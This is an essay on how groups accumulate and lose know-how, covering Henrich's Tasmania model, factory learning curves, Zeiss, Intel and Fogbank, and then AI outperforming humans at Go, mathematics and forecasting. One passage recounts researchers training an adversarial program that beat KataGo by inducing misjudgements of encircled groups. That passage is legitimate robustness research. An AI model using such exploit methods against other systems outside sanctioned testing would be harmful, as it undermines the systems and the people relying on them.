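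Half the chains had grey plants, and their scores rose by about 17 points per generation from a starting level of around 660. The other half had coloured plants, although colour made no difference to what the plants needed, and these chains showed no significant improvement. Many of their members matched the nutrients to the plants' colours, giving red nutrients to red plants and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones, which cost about five times as much as the best solution.

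People in both halves usually chose to learn from the highest scorer (72% of the time with grey plants and 78% with coloured ones), so a failure to copy success can't explain the difference. But people explored more with the grey plants, where about 78% of solutions were unique, compared with 52% with the coloured ones. People can only copy solutions that someone has tried, and here an attractive theory led them to try fewer. Random noise in the scores also made it harder to notice that the theory was wrong.

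So reasoning can help or hurt, depending on whether it leads people toward good options or away from them. Someone with a correct theory of the plants could have given the best solution on the first attempt.

### How an island might lose its tools

If selection needs variety, then the number of people trying things should matter. The main example in Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich estimates that the whole Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. Some of the Tasmanians' ancestors had been better equipped. At Rocky Cape, a site in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about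 7,000 years old, and one for every 15 in layers about 4,000 years old, after which bone tools disappeared.

Henrich built a simple model of how isolation could do this. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled of $N$ people who learn from one another. Copying is difficult, so a typical copy falls short of the original by an amount $\alpha$. People also make different mistakes, so the copies vary. The size of this variation is $\beta$, and a lucky few turn out better than the original. If $\bar z$ is the group's average skill, then its change from one generation to the next is

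$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

The best of $N$ people is on average $\beta \ln N$ above the group's mean, so a larger group has a better expert to copy. The average copy falls short of that expert by $\alpha - 0.577\beta$, which is a bit less than $\alpha$ because the lucky copies pull the average up. (The constant 0.577 comes from the particular bell-shaped curve, with a long upper tail, that Henrich uses for the copies.) Average skill grows if the expert's lead is larger than the loss in copying, which requires

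$$N > e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

For a skill with $\alpha/\beta = 7$, the threshold group size is $e^{6.423}$, or about 616 people. In a smaller group, the skill gets worse each generation, even if everyone copies the best person available. If the skill is a bit harder to copy, with $\alpha/\beta = 8$, the group needs about 1,670 people.

Henrich estimates that a Tasmanian skill had around 800 learners, based on a population of 4,000 minus children, older people and the sex that didn't do the task. A group of this size would slowly get better at the easier skill and lose the harder one. This matches his reading of the record, in which Tasmanian stone tools improved somewhat while more complex equipment disappeared. But the ratios of 7 and 8 are only illustrative, because nobody had measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for any of these tools.

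### Do bigger populations have better tools?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. They say bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians definitely gave up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make. If they are right, the difficulty of copying can't explain the loss.

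Some archaeologists have suggested instead that the Tasmanians dropped tools that weren't worth making in their climate. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar climate ten degrees further south, had bows, nets, harpoons, sewn clothing and many bone tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. His reply to the climate argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why people would lose an easy tool and keep difficult ones. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues leave Tasmania for a separate paper and say that little in the theory depends on it.

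They do defend the model. Vaesen and colleagues had pointed out that the result depends on people copying the best person, and that there is no link between population size and skill if everyone copies a parent or does what most people do. Henrich's 2004 paper had already considered a mixture. If learners copy the best person a fraction $p$ of the time and a parent otherwise, the formula becomes

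$$\Delta \bar z = p\,[-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)]$$

The change is slower, but the threshold stays the same for any $p$ above zero. Henrich and colleagues add that hunter-gatherers do seem to learn first from their parents and then from more successful people. One weakness of the new formula is that it assumes children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents, since it gives no change when $p$ is zero. If they do lose something, the group would need to be larger than the formula implies.

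Learners can also practise more, as Vaesen and colleagues note, so a group that has lost its best makers of nets won't necessarily lose the skill of making them.

Comparisons between societies give mixed results. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing gear in ten Oceanic societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The relationship was far from perfect. The Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000 people, had only 19 kinds. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also found that population size predicted the number and complexity of tools in 40 farming and herding groups.

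However, Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and only two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported population size as a cause. Four found that only environmental risk (roughly, how likely people were to run short of food) mattered. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) likewise reports that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does.

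Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies used census figures, whereas the model is about the number of people who share information. A band of 50 may learn from thousands of neighbours. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because it's difficult to find out who learned from whom centuries ago. Specialization could also explain the positive results, since larger societies tend to have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith gets more practice than someone who also farms. The link seems fairly likely for farming societies and doubtful for hunter-gatherers.

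Laboratory experiments can at least control who sees what. Derex and colleagues had 366 male students draw arrowheads or fishing nets on a computer in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student played 15 rounds after watching a demonstration, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. In the larger groups, tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve. But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and found that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that researchers can analyse such data at different levels and must match their conclusions to the level they use. For example, the best arrowhead in a group of 16 might be better than the best in a pair, even if the average arrowhead is no better. In Henrich's model, the best arrowhead matters most because it's the one people will copy.

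In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn an image-editing task over ten laboratory generations, with access to either one or five members of the previous generation. Performance kept improving across generations only when people could learn from five. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the first generation to tie difficult knots, and the skill declined faster in later generations when learners had a single teacher.

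### What counts as a learner

Henrich's model doesn't require the learners to be human. If the number of connected learners drives progress, a large population of AI systems could benefit from its size just as humanity does. *What makes us smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) criticises the "myth of the heroic brain", the idea that innovation comes from the power of individual minds. That is a good objection to expecting one brilliant machine to outdo humanity (Grace makes much the same point with Alice and Bob), but a weaker objection to expecting a million machines to do so.

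Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, uses Henrich's work to argue that even an individual's general intelligence depends on a collective, and concludes that making AI models bigger can't by itself produce general intelligence. The premise is plausible, but a model trained on humanity's writings already has a lot of what the collective produced, and Henrich's argument doesn't rule out a population of models adding to it.

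However, a million copies of an AI improve as a population only if they try different things or learn from different experiences, and then adopt whatever works best. Copying an AI's file loses nothing, so $\alpha$ is zero and no skill decays, even with few copies. This is a major advantage over people, who need a large population just to keep their skills. But exact copying also produces no variation, so $\beta$ is zero too, and the formula gives no change whatever the value of $N$.

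If they do this deliberately, so that $\beta$ is above zero, and copying still loses nothing, a million copies would gain about $14.4\beta$ in each round of trying and copying, and a billion would gain about $21.3\beta$. A thousand times as many learners would make progress only about 50% faster, because the benefit grows with the logarithm of $N$. Halving the length of a round would double the pace. On this model, the main advantage of AI systems over people would be faster rounds, since a human generation takes decades. How much faster depends on how long it takes to see whether a change worked. The formula also has no upper limit, whereas the wheel in Lille could never have gone faster than 154 metres per hour.

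It may not be best for the copies to share everything immediately. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, reports that know-how accumulates better in larger groups and in groups whose members are only partly connected. A plausible reason is that partly separate groups explore different options for longer. Copies of one model might be especially prone to the trouble that the coloured plants caused, because if one copy favours a wrong idea, the others probably will too. Developers could reduce this risk by using several different models or by making some copies work separately for a while.

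AI could also shift the balance between copying and reasoning. Derex and Boyd say that people copy partly because working things out takes an individual so much time and energy. An AI can do a lot of thinking with little effort, so it could ask why each step of an inherited recipe is there, where a busy cook would just follow it. It could test its answer about the wheel within minutes, but if it didn't know about cyanide, it might take years to learn whether it was right about cassava.

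## How organisations gain, hold and lose know-how

Feedback comes much faster in a factory than with cassava. Factories make the same thing repeatedly and record the hours and defects, and a few have shared these records with economists. The records are the best measurements available of how quickly a group builds up practical know-how and how much remains when its members leave.

### The learning curve

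In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright pointed out that planes get cheaper to build as a factory makes more of them, and that the savings follow a pattern. Each time the total number built doubled, the labour and materials needed per plane fell by about 20%. Economists call this learning by doing, because it comes from repeated production and not from new theory. The pattern itself is the learning curve, or Wright's law. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, an economist's study of aircraft production, writes it as

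$$L_i = A\,E_i^{\,\theta}$$

Here $L_i$ is the labour that goes into plane $i$, $A$ is the labour that went into the first, and $E_i$ is experience, which in the simplest version is the number of planes built so far. The exponent $\theta$ is negative, so each doubling of experience cuts the labour by a fraction $1 - 2^{\theta}$. For a 20% cut, $\theta$ is about −0.32.

A thousand units is almost ten doublings, so if the whole cost follows the same curve, the thousandth unit costs about $0.8^{9.97}$, or 11%, as much as the first. Most of the saving comes early. The tenth unit costs 48% as much as the first and the hundredth 23%, but after the thousandth it takes another 7,600 units for the cost to halve again.

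The curve depends on cumulative output, not calendar time. A factory that makes 50 units a year takes 20 years to reach its thousandth, while one that makes 1,000 a year takes one. A newcomer with enough money can therefore move down the curve in less time than the established firm took. The newcomer's first unit costs about nine times as much as its thousandth, but all thousand together cost only about 47% more than if every one had been as cheap as the last.

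An AI that ran many plants and pooled what they learned could move down the learning curve faster still. There would be a limit to its speed, because a thousand units that all start on the same day can't benefit from one another's mistakes. Practice in a simulator would also help, if the simulator included whatever causes trouble on the real line.

However, it is hard to be sure that higher output causes costs to fall. Output usually grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate, and lower costs also bring in more orders, so the cause may run the other way. American production in the Second World War is a useful check, because the military ordered what it needed largely regardless of cost. Experience seems to account for only about half of the fall in costs there, and the rest followed a trend over time that did not depend on how much each plant produced. A newcomer who speeds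 up production may therefore gain noticeably less than the simple curve implies.

### Learning or better cranes?

Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) note that gains from experience range from a few per cent in some tasks that people do alone to tenfold in group work such as assembling airframes. This fits the idea that much know-how lies in how people work together. But they also warn that much of what looks like learning is actually expensive investment, such as training the workforce and assigning extra engineers in the first months.

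The best-known example is the Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards built by the thousand during the Second World War. The labour per ship fell so quickly that economists treated them as a textbook case of learning by doing. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records in the National Archives to find how much the yards had invested in equipment. Estimates of the learning rate were sensitive to whether this investment was included. The records on quality also showed that part of the gain came from building worse ships.

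Suppose a shipyard's labour per ship halves while its cumulative output doubles three times. That looks like a learning rate of about 21% per doubling. But if new cranes alone would have cut the labour by 30%, learning accounts for only a further 29% fall, or about 11% per doubling. Choosing the right cranes takes some know-how, but a newcomer could have bought them on its first day. The learning curve therefore probably overstates how much of an old firm's advantage consists of know-how.

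### The second shift

It isn't obvious whether what workers at a plant learn stays in their own skills and memory or becomes part of the line's layout, tools and procedures. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used detailed data from a large carmaker's assembly plant as it began making new models. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks.

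The plant began with one shift and added a second some weeks later. If the know-how had been in the first shift's workers, the newcomers should have started with about as many defects as the first shift had in its first week. Instead, they started at roughly the level the first shift had reached by then. On a scale where the first shift started at 100 defects, it had got down to 30. If $w$ is the share of the improvement that was in the workers, the new shift should have started at $30 + 70w$. It started near 30, so $w$ was apparently close to zero.

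The existing workers could also have taught the newcomers, in which case people did hold some of the knowledge but passed it on within days. Either way, the second shift didn't need eight weeks to acquire it. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the workers retained little of the knowledge, although much of it came through them. For example, a worker notices that a door seal keeps slipping, the plant's defect-tracking system records the problem, and an engineer changes the fixture that holds the door. After that, someone who has never heard of the problem will fit the seal correctly.

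This knowledge may not be written down anywhere. It might be embodied in the position of a bracket that someone moved by two centimetres. An AI that had read all the manuals would lack it, but an AI that took over running the plant would get it along with the building, as Grace's factory owner does. Car assembly is an especially favourable case, though, because each worker's task is short and is repeated hundreds of times a day.

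### How Lockheed got worse at building planes

Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, and gave Benkard data on the labour hours each one took. For the first few years, the hours per plane fell along a classic learning curve. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose, and years later they were still well above that low.

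Benkard tried several explanations, including a three-month strike in 1977 and the cost of changing the pace of production, and none of them fitted well. What did fit was a model in which experience decays:

$$E_t = \delta\,E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

Here $q_{t-1}$ is the number of planes finished in the previous month and $\delta$ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Benkard estimated $\delta$ at about 0.96. Over twelve months that compounds to $0.96^{12} \approx 0.61$, so Lockheed lost about 39% of its experience every year and had to replace it by building more planes.

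A firm that forgets at this rate can't keep learning indefinitely. If it makes $q$ planes every month, its experience levels off at

$$\frac{q}{1-\delta} = 25\,q$$

which is the equivalent of about two years' production, however long it has been in business. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Held steady, those rates would give experience worth about 8 planes and 88 planes. With the learning rates of 35–40% that Benkard found once the model included forgetting, the slower line would need more than four times as much labour per plane.

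This could happen without any individual forgetting anything. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't get them back. Its agreement with the machinists' union also let senior workers fill vacant jobs and, during layoffs, displace junior colleagues, so a single vacancy could put as many as ten people into new positions. Some workers may also have forgotten how to do certain tasks, since one assembly could take four weeks and a worker might not repeat a task for a long time. Industry executives told Benkard that they avoided even changes meant to improve efficiency, because these disrupted workers' routines.

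Experience was also surprisingly specific. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a version of the plane with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, and built it in the same plants. Benkard's estimates imply that only about 70% of the production tasks carried over. If experience carries over only partly between two versions of one aircraft, Hugh-Jones's guess that AI would have to learn occupations one at a time looks more plausible, at least for manual production.

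Lockheed may be an extreme case. Earlier researchers also reported rapid forgetting in the Liberty shipyards, but *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used the original records and found much lower rates. American production data for army tanks also show little sign of forgetting. Forgetting is probably worst where know-how depends on workers who come and go, as at Lockheed, and mildest where it is built into the plant, as in the car factory.

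A company could keep a copy of each AI worker through a slump, which would bring $\delta$ close to 1 for whatever the AI had learned. After ten years at 42 planes a year, a firm that forgot nothing would have the experience of 420 planes, compared with about 87 for a firm like Lockheed. If the learning curve continued that far, the first firm would need about a third as much labour per plane as the second. It would have this advantage even if its AI learned no faster than people do.

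### The mirrors at Zeiss

Zeiss, a German company, does a much more demanding version of the work in the telescope workshop imagined earlier. It makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. On the blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith explains that if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. He argues that nobody knows how Zeiss does it, including the people who work there, and that each employee has a different set of small tricks and may not be aware of all of them. His evidence is that China has not managed to copy the mirrors. He reasons that if a blueprint were enough, hackers would have stolen it, and if a few former employees could explain the process, someone would have paid them to.

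Zeiss's own figures support the claim that the work is spread very widely. About 2,000 of the 8,500 people in its chip-equipment business work on the latest generation of the technology, alongside a network of more than 1,200 partners, and development has taken over 30 years. No one person could know everything this work involves, even if all 2,000 had written down everything they knew. Knowledge can be too much for one person without being tacit, as with Hayek's shippers and estate agents. If Zeiss's knowledge is like that, an AI with access to the company's files could know more about the process than any employee.

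The same account suggests that anyone trying to copy Zeiss's mirrors would also need similar measuring equipment. Workers have to measure each mirror several times during production, to within a fraction of a nanometre, using a device that weighs about 150 tons and sits in a vacuum chamber. Without such a device, even someone who had learned every technique used at Zeiss wouldn't know where to polish.

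China has tried to buy the know-how for the rest of the machine. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of engineers recruited from Western firms. A Reuters source quoted in heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* thought this would have been impossible without former staff of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines. About 100 graduates were taking ASML components apart and putting them back together. The prototype was large and crude and had not yet produced working chips. TrendForce reports that it lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the team couldn't get optics as good as Zeiss's, although a Chinese institute was developing its own.

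Smith is right that the mirrors have been unusually hard to copy, but the prototype shows that recruiting people can transfer a good deal of know-how that isn't in any blueprint. As with French steel, the obstacle may be a lack of equipment as much as a lack of skill. Smith thinks AI could weaken the barrier anyway by recording what workers do and quickly testing small improvements.

### Copying without understanding

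Intel, the American chipmaker, found a way to move a process between factories even though its own engineers didn't fully understand it. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a recorded talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel leader describes the policy, which gives every factory the same equipment and recipe, and even the same paint and floor tiles.

Before Copy Exactly, engineers at each new factory adjusted the process to suit themselves, often with good reason. Each factory then had to relearn much of the process on its own. One new factory opened three months late because of a fault in the chips, and took about a year to match the original plant's yield (the share of chips that work). These changes caused trouble because hundreds of steps affected one another in ways nobody could predict. The length of a cooling hose once ruined a process. Under Copy Exactly, engineers matched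 the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them to those in the original plant, and new factories got the same yield as the original from the start.

If a measurement at the new factory comes out wrong, the rule also forbids the natural reaction of adjusting some other setting to correct it. The engineers have to find the difference that caused it, which is much easier when there are few differences. Two possible causes can combine in four ways, whereas 20 can combine in more than a million. At one factory, the engineers narrowed the search for a subtle fault in the metal wiring to two possible causes, and within a week they had traced it to a typing error in a recipe.

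Copy Exactly therefore weakens the idea that people must understand a process, or put their know-how into words, before they can reproduce it. But it relies heavily on personal contact. China Daily (2006) reported that Intel's employees spent more than a year at a development laboratory in Oregon, each learning a small piece of the new recipe to take home. An outsider would have neither the laboratory nor a working factory to compare with. Intel's engineers also don't use the method to develop the next generation of chips, because there is nothing yet to copy.

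### A material nobody could make any more

Organisations sometimes lose a process completely. In 2000 the American government decided to refurbish an old type of nuclear warhead that needed a classified material code-named Fogbank. According to a 2009 report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, the nuclear agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and the agency had dismantled all of the plant except a small pilot line.

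Engineers used historical records to rebuild the process for making Fogbank and constructed a new plant, but the material they produced was purer than the original and didn't work. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts that the original had depended on an impurity that the new process removed. The engineers changed the process to put the impurity back, and production succeeded in 2008. The agency had spent $69 million on the problem, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

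The original makers may never have known that the impurity mattered. If so, even a thorough interview before they retired would not have revealed its importance, and an AI that had read everything they wrote would have missed it too. Copying the old process exactly, with the old ingredients, would have kept the impurity.

Bad management caused some of the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a group that favours arms reduction, reads the auditors' report as evidence of bad management rather than lost expertise. The agency had known from the start that Fogbank was a serious risk and had planned two years to relearn the process, but it opened the new plant about a year late and didn't use the pilot line as intended. But an agency that still knew how to make the material would not have needed two years to relearn it.

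People who had never made Fogbank worked out how to make it within eight years of the decision to restart production, despite poor records and a badly run project. Much of that time was spent on the new plant. By August 2009 the agency described the new material as at least as good as the old, in answers reprinted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Better records might have saved part of that time. The staff at Rocky Flats, a now-closed Colorado plant that made the cores of nuclear weapons, documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) credits those documents with helping its engineers make better decisions decades later. But those engineers already work on the same kind of component, so they have the background to recognise which old details matter.

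## Tasks at which AI has already outdone everyone

Fogbank's makers had to produce a batch to find out whether their recipe worked. Other tasks need no factory or materials, and anyone can quickly check the result. AI has already outdone all of humanity at a few of these, including some that people had worked on for generations.

### Go from the rules alone

People have played Go for more than 2,500 years, and a good player inherits proverbs, famous games, and joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules and random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

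Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before each move, a search uses these numbers to explore about 1,600 continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen at a glance. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

Here $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and $\pi_a$ is the weight that the search gave to move $a$. A small extra term keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The network therefore learns to estimate in a single pass what the search took 1,600 steps to find, and the next search starts from a better network. Because the rules determine who won, every game automatically supplies a correct answer to learn from.

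After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million such games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In May 2017, Master also beat five Chinese professionals who discussed their moves as a team. They played only one game, but it's about as close as Go has come to a match between an AI and an organised group of experts.

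AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the joseki that professionals use, then dropped some of them in favour of variations that people hadn't played. It was slow to learn ladders, a simple capturing pattern that human beginners learn in their first lessons. A similar network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves but worse at winning.

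Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite conclusions from AlphaGo Zero. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky emphasised that it had discarded centuries of accumulated Go knowledge and got better as a result, using one fairly simple method. Hanson replied on his blog that computer science has long had simple general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that these never added up to anything like general human ability.

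Yudkowsky seems right that know-how can be dispensable even when a large community has refined it for millennia, which is a problem for anyone who thinks an old tradition must contain things a newcomer couldn't work out. But Hanson is right that Go is an unusual task. A computer can reproduce the game perfectly, so the program could play 4.9 million practice games in three days, whereas nobody could polish that many telescope mirrors in that time.

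Even in Go, a program that is far better than people at ordinary play can have a weakness that people can find, at least with a computer's help. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a public Go program that uses much the same method as AlphaGo Zero. Their program won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to misjudge large encircled groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play.

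### Fifty thousand players against one

In 1999, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a single game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. It is the best-known test of how much a crowd can gain by pooling its efforts in a board game. The crowd voted on each move and had about a day to think. Four young players recommended moves, and anyone could post analysis on a public forum. One of the four, a 15-year-old American named Irina Krush, suggested a new idea on the tenth move that gave Kasparov serious trouble.

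Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had put more effort into it than into any other game. The World team almost certainly played better than any of its members could have alone, though some of them used chess programs and Kasparov could read their forum. The team's organisation mattered a lot. Three years earlier, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd that voted with little time for discussion.

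Pooling therefore brought a crowd of mostly ordinary players up to roughly the level of the champion, but not clearly past it. Elo ratings give some idea of whether it could have closed the gap in Go. A player who is $D$ points ahead should score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

per game on average. Silver and colleagues rated the larger AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and the version that beat Lee at 3,739. Suppose, generously, that a huge team of Go players was 300 points stronger than the version that beat Lee. It would still be 1,146 points behind AlphaGo Zero and would expect to win about one game in 700. Ratings based mostly on games between programs may exaggerate such gaps, but there is a lot of room for error here.

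### Three problems from 2026

Mathematics is a better test than Go of whether AI can outdo humanity at something people care about for its own sake. Everyone in the field has had a chance to try a famous open problem and to build on one another's work.

Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991. A wave can focus sharply at one moment, as when ripples converge on a point, and the conjecture says roughly that the focusing is much milder when averaged over time. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026 and the next day translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI published both versions that month, alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. For one of those, the Kakeya conjecture, people had got only as far as three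 dimensions, in 2025.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis dates from about 1999. It concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether $n$ statements can each be made true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps, and the best method that people had proved to work took about $1.307^n$. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least

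$$2^{\delta n} \text{ steps, for some fixed } \delta > 0$$

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, $n$, in the worst case. Its proof was checked in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, and an internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The exponent in the running time for 3-SAT now grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

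Mathematicians have worked on the invariant subspace problem since at least the 1950s. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an ordinary infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some smaller part of the space, other than the zero vector alone, into itself. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator that doesn't. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, a Spanish mathematics blog, reported that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The Swedish mathematician Per Enflo had built such operators on a different kind of space in the 1970s. In 2023 he posted an argument that none exists on a Hilbert space, but the new counterexample shows that he was wrong.

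On these three problems, AI did better than all people together had done, like the first AI to solve a problem of difficulty 10 in Grace's example. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, the models had learned the definitions, the known techniques and the problems themselves from the human literature. Mathematicians also have tacit knowledge, such as a feel for which approaches will fail. The models may have picked this up from published proofs, or they may have tried enough approaches not to need it.

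Announcements of solved problems don't show how many others the same models failed to solve. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gives a more representative picture. In October it gave five systems ten problems that people had solved without yet publishing the solutions, and thirty experts graded the anonymous answers. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine, and the OpenAI model it was built on solved seven by itself, for a total cost of $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The writing was often poor, and the models were better at using earlier work than at crediting it. Only four of the OpenAI model's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

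### What a checker is worth

Go and mathematics are both checkable tasks. Suppose an AI has only a one in 10,000 chance of finding a correct proof on any attempt. In 50,000 independent attempts, it finds at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 99\%$$

and a proof checker picks it out. The other attempts cost computing time but do no harm. An AI with a reliable checker can therefore succeed despite being wrong almost all the time.

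Now suppose the checker is a reasonably good judge that lets through 1% of wrong answers. If $p$ is the chance that an attempt is right and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

assuming the judge always accepts a right answer. With $p = 0.0001$ and $f = 0.01$, that is only about 1%. More attempts just produce more convincing mistakes. A training process that rewards whatever the judge accepts would have the same problem, since it would mostly reward errors.

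This probably explains much of why AI has gone furthest in games and proofs. These tasks are also entirely symbolic, and they require no physical trials or know-how found only in someone else's factory. It's hard to tell how much each of these features contributes because they usually occur together.

### Forecasting

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where human limitations are severe. In many other tasks, they think people are already close to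 the limit set by irreducible error, which comes from randomness in the events themselves.

This limit is easy to see in the score that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses to compare two forecasters. If an event happens, a forecaster's score against an opponent is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Suppose the true probability, given everything anyone could know, is $p$. A forecaster who says $q$ will lose to one who says $p$ by an average of

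$$100\left[p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

points. This is never negative, so nobody can beat a forecaster who already says $p$. If $p$ is 70%, someone who says 60% loses about 2 points per question, and someone who says 39% loses about 20.

The second figure is roughly how far behind AI was when the two made their prediction. Metaculus compares its best bots with ten professional forecasters, whom it picks for their track records. A team of the top ten bots lost by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it lost by 0.26 in the summer, a gap that could easily be chance. The four best individual forecasters were still people. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, so adding more AI forecasters doesn't help if most of them are worse.

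AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September. No AI had won before. But de Neufville, writing in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) while that contest was still running, cautioned that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. A bot can research every question and update every forecast, but many of its human rivals don't have the time.

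The comparison with professionals is stricter but also has limits. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* shows that it used only 99 questions, and the margin of error ran from the bots being almost 5 points behind to more than 2 points ahead, so it could have missed a meaningful difference. The questions ranged from petrol prices to elections, so they didn't test geopolitics alone, and all were settled within months. The professionals had three days for each question and could talk to one another, while the bots had 90 minutes.

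Other comparisons have similar results, but they are more disputed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI has probably matched elite human forecasters on another set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, saying that AI hasn't matched the company's forecasters in its work for clients. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, and it concedes that its sample is small.

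Stories of profits are weaker evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. That takes about 16 doublings, which someone staking everything on each fair coin flip would manage about once in 60,000 tries, and bloggers rarely hear from the people who fail. The founder's AI may well be good, but a single spectacular result can't show that it is.

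Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly survived. AI has matched the best people but hasn't clearly passed them. This could happen if people were already near the limit, or if AI were partway through a continuing rise. Results from the next few seasons should help distinguish the two. Metaculus could also average the bots' forecasts with the professionals'. If the combination did clearly better than either team, neither could have been at the limit.

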